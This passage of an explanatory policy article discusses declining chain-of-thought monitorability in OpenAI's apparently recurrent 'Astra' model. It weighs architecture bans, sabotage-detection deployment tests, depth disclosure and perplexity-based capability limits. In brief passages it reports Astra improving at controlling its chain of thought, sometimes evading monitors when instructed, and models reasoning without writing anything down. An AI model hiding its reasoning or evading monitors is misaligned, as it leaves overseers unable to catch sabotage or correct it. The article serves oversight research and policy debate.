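Pachocki blames the decline on three developments. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and much more capable without writing anything. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper and has since joined OpenAI, also attributes the decline to greater intelligence, not to the new architecture.

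Others are not convinced. Redwood Research says the cause is unclear, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* accepts that growing capability explains much of the decline, but argues that the fall is too steep to fit the earlier trend. It also notes that in OpenAI's March research, training made models worse at controlling their chains of thought, whereas Astra got better at it during training.

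OpenAI could test its explanation by training a similar model without the loop and comparing the two, but outsiders can't. If OpenAI is right, forbidding recurrence would not have prevented the decline, and ordinary Transformers will also become harder to monitor as they improve. In that case, regulating architecture would not keep reasoning readable.

### What it costs to keep reasoning readable

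Some researchers use the term *monitorability tax* for what developers give up to keep a model's reasoning readable. Kahn reports that in published studies looped Transformers have matched standard ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. If those figures applied to the largest models, a developer who insisted on a standard design would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance.

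These figures probably overstate what OpenAI would have given up by building Astra without recurrence, because they describe looped Transformers in general and OpenAI says it used the technique sparingly. A developer can also give up less by looping a few layers a few times, though this loses some readable reasoning. Another option is to use a smaller model, which has to write down more of its reasoning, and run it for longer.

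Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year running a readable model, and a looped model whose reasoning cannot be read would save it between $1 billion and $1.8 billion of that. Suppose also that a disaster involving the model would cost $200 billion. If the saving is $1 billion, society does better to keep the readable model as long as readability lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by more than 0.5 percentage points. If the saving is $1.8 billion, the threshold is 0.9 points. These figures are invented, and nobody can yet estimate such a small change in risk with any confidence.

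Developers get some benefit in return for the tax, since they use chains of thought to find faults in their tests and to learn why a model failed. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers, because a mistake by a more capable model can do more damage. A company that can't tell what its model is doing may have to hold it back, however cheap it is to run. But in the two-firm game, even though both firms benefit from legibility, each still has reason to drop it if the saving is larger than the benefit.

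### Forbidding certain architectures

In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion among AI safety researchers, one participant argues that companies should promise not to train models that reason in neuralese at all. The main advantage of this promise is that the company commits before training, when it has much less to lose by choosing another design. Once a model has been trained, hundreds of people have worked on it, the company has spent a great deal of money, and nearly everyone involved has a reason to want it released. If someone then produces worrying evidence, the people involved will argue over how to interpret it.

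Waiting for evidence may also take too long. A new architecture might be no harder to monitor than a standard one at first, but get harder to monitor more quickly as developers improve it. Suppose the amount of reasoning a model can do without writing it down doubles every year with a standard design and every six months with a new one. If both start at 1, they reach 1.4 and 2 after six months, a gap that noisy tests might not show. After two years the gap is much larger, at 4 and 16, but by then the developer may have built several generations of models on the new design.

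Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, takes the opposite view of the politics. He thinks it is easier to get an architecture removed from the next model when there is already clear evidence that it does harm. England banned combustible walls after the Grenfell fire, which fits his view. However, a developer who learns of the harm from a disaster learns of it too late, and a careful test might find it only after the company has committed to the architecture.

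A ban also has to define what it forbids. Unlimited recurrence is easy to define, and one participant in the discussion favours banning it for that reason. Limited loops are harder to regulate because running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as running 120 layers once. A ban on loops would therefore forbid only one of two designs that allow equally long unwritten reasoning. A limit on depth would apply equally to both, but nobody knows where to set it. A limit of twice GPT-4's depth would apparently permit Astra, which is already harder to monitor than its predecessor.

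Some people at OpenAI object to protecting chains of thought by rule. Joshua Achiam called them too fragile to rely on for long-term safety, and said that strategies that depend on them staying legible are "definitely doomed". Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that the prospect of something breaking eventually is no reason to break it now, especially when nobody has a replacement. Shavit's reply is a persuasive argument for a temporary ban. Achiam's warning is still a good reason for a company not to make a ban its whole safety plan, since a model can stay within a limit on depth while revealing less and less of its reasoning.

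### Deploying a model only while monitoring works

Hubinger proposes that companies test the finished model instead of restricting its design. A company would use a new model, even internally, only if the model could not complete difficult acts of sabotage without a monitor catching it. Testers would try hard to draw out the model's abilities, because the test is meant to measure what the model could do undetected, not what it usually does. The monitor could use any method the company uses in practice, including reading the model's internal numbers.

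This rule targets what overseers care about, which is whether they can monitor a model. If better interpretability makes neuralese harmless, a company can prove it and go ahead. The rule also stops an ordinary Transformer that becomes impossible to monitor, which a ban on architectures would not. A company whose model fails can either build a better monitor or undo whatever made the model harder to monitor. People who disagree about the value of chains of thought could therefore accept the same rule.

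Hubinger admits that deciding how hard the testers should try is probably the most difficult part. If they make little effort, a model could pass because they failed to discover what it can do, but if they train it intensively to beat the monitor, every model might fail. A company under pressure to release its model will be tempted to make less effort.

His critic expects this argument to recur with every new model and to end in release each time. The critic also doubts that a company would undo a bad design, because that means repeating an enormously expensive training run. The critic thinks the company would more likely adjust the finished model until it passed.

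The tests also cover only behaviours that someone has thought of. Testers who look for sabotage may miss a model that flatters its users into bad decisions. A person reading the model's chain of thought might notice behaviour that nobody had planned to test for. A good score can therefore overstate how much overseers understand. Outcome tests commonly have this weakness, but it is worse here because relying on the score could lead a company to give up the readable text that might have revealed the gap.

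### Making companies disclose their designs

During the Astra dispute, people argued on social media about a design that almost none of them had seen. Dean Ball, who works on AI policy at OpenAI, compared this to investors shouting about a company's finances instead of reading its audited accounts. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published nine days after the first report, describes something like an audit.

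It asks each company to do three things:

- Report the opaque serial depth of its models, and have an outside organisation verify the figures.
- Share evidence about how monitorable the models are, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts run their own tests.
- Publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky and how it will weigh performance against monitorability.

The reports would cover any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes the company does not plan to sell. Redwood Research includes prototypes because a company can abandon a bad architecture more easily at that stage. The verifiers could interview employees and give them a confidential way to report false figures, so they might not need to see the designs. The company could state the depth as a multiple of an openly available model's depth,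 much as Pachocki did with GPT-4.

Disclosure is easier to agree on than a ban because nobody has to decide in advance how much depth is too much. It would also let rivals find out sooner if a company had broken a promise, and early detection is what allows the firms in the two-firm game to keep a rule without a regulator. The participant who argued for a ban likes disclosure because companies have less motive to manipulate a test if they only have to publish the result than if it decides whether they can use the model.

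The obvious objection to disclosure is that it prevents nothing. On the day OpenAI began rolling out Astra, it announced that Astra was harder to monitor, and it continued the rollout. Publishing the figures could even encourage a race if companies learn that a rival has gained from greater depth. Achiam worries that public discussion of technical methods helps other developers build powerful models, and Redwood Research accepts that its proposal would reveal some intellectual property. But a single figure for depth reveals much less than a design does, so the objection about revealing technical information is stronger against the detailed evidence than against the basic report.

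### Limiting capability until understanding catches up

By September Pachocki had concluded that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He wrote that no company had solved the problem well enough to keep developing models at full speed for much longer, and called for mandatory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that OpenAI promised not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit", without defining that limit.

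On 22 November he made a broader proposal in an essay called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree not to build models above a certain level of capability until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* explains that an industry standard would set the first limit and define what developers must achieve before passing it.

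He suggests basing the limit partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, the score for that token is −log *p*, and the average over many tokens is the log-perplexity. A lower score means better predictions. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 in later models. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the models' typical probability for the correct token rose from about 37% to 45%. Skills in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged during this seemingly small change.

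The best argument for shared limits is that they don't depend on knowing why models are becoming harder to monitor. If growing capability is the cause, as OpenAI believes, limiting capability addresses it directly, unlike a ban on recurrence. Pachocki also warns that from 2027 AI systems could help make fundamental advances in training, which might widen the gap between capability and monitoring. A limit that bound every leading developer would remove the fear of falling behind a rival who ignored the danger.

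Perplexity misses much of what a model can do, which Pachocki lists as a weakness. Letting a model write a chain of thought makes it far more capable but does not improve its perplexity. This omission may also be partly useful for keeping reasoning readable. A perplexity limit would restrict how well models predict text, an ability that helps them do more without writing, but would leave developers free to improve written reasoning. It would not guarantee that the written reasoning stayed honest, and the extra capability could still be dangerous.

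The measure has more serious problems. Developers calculate perplexity on different texts, and computer code is easier to predict than a novel. They also divide text into tokens differently, and a long token is harder to guess than a short one. Two companies could therefore report different scores for equally capable models. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft's AI chief made this objection, and Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Pachocki admits that scores are hard to compare, but thinks companies could find a common method if they committed to openness.

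Setting the limit is difficult too. Mint reports Pachocki's warning that nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach, because some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, a small drop in perplexity may represent a large gain in ability. A limit slightly too generous could then permit a much more capable model than intended.

Pachocki has not named a first limit, a starting date or a milestone. The milestone matters most, because developers could claim to have met a vague one whenever they wanted to continue, and an unreachable one would make a temporary limit permanent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the proposal. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that he connected it with the safety accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September, which is not legally enforceable.

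### What the proposals would have meant for Astra

How the proposals would apply to Astra depends heavily on details that their supporters have not yet settled. The table assumes that the report about recurrent depth was correct.

| Rule | Likely effect on Astra |
|---|---|
| No recurrence of any kind | OpenAI would have had to use another design |
| No unlimited recurrence | None |
| Deployment only if monitors catch sabotage | Uncertain, because Astra sometimes evaded monitors when told to |
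| Disclosure of depth | OpenAI could have released it, but outsiders would have verified its depth |
| Shared limit on capability | Unknown, because nobody has proposed a figure |

Companies could adopt several of these rules at once. The participant who wanted to ban neuralese suggested combining the ban with Hubinger's test, so that testers would face fewer arguments over exotic designs and interpretability researchers would have more time. The test would catch ordinary Transformers that had become hard to monitor. Disclosure would help outsiders enforce both rules.

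An agreement between companies would not bind a developer who refused to join, so a lasting rule would probably need government backing. President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Democrats' victories in the November elections could renew efforts in Congress to establish safety rules, and that some lawmakers were discussing a dedicated Senate committee on AI.
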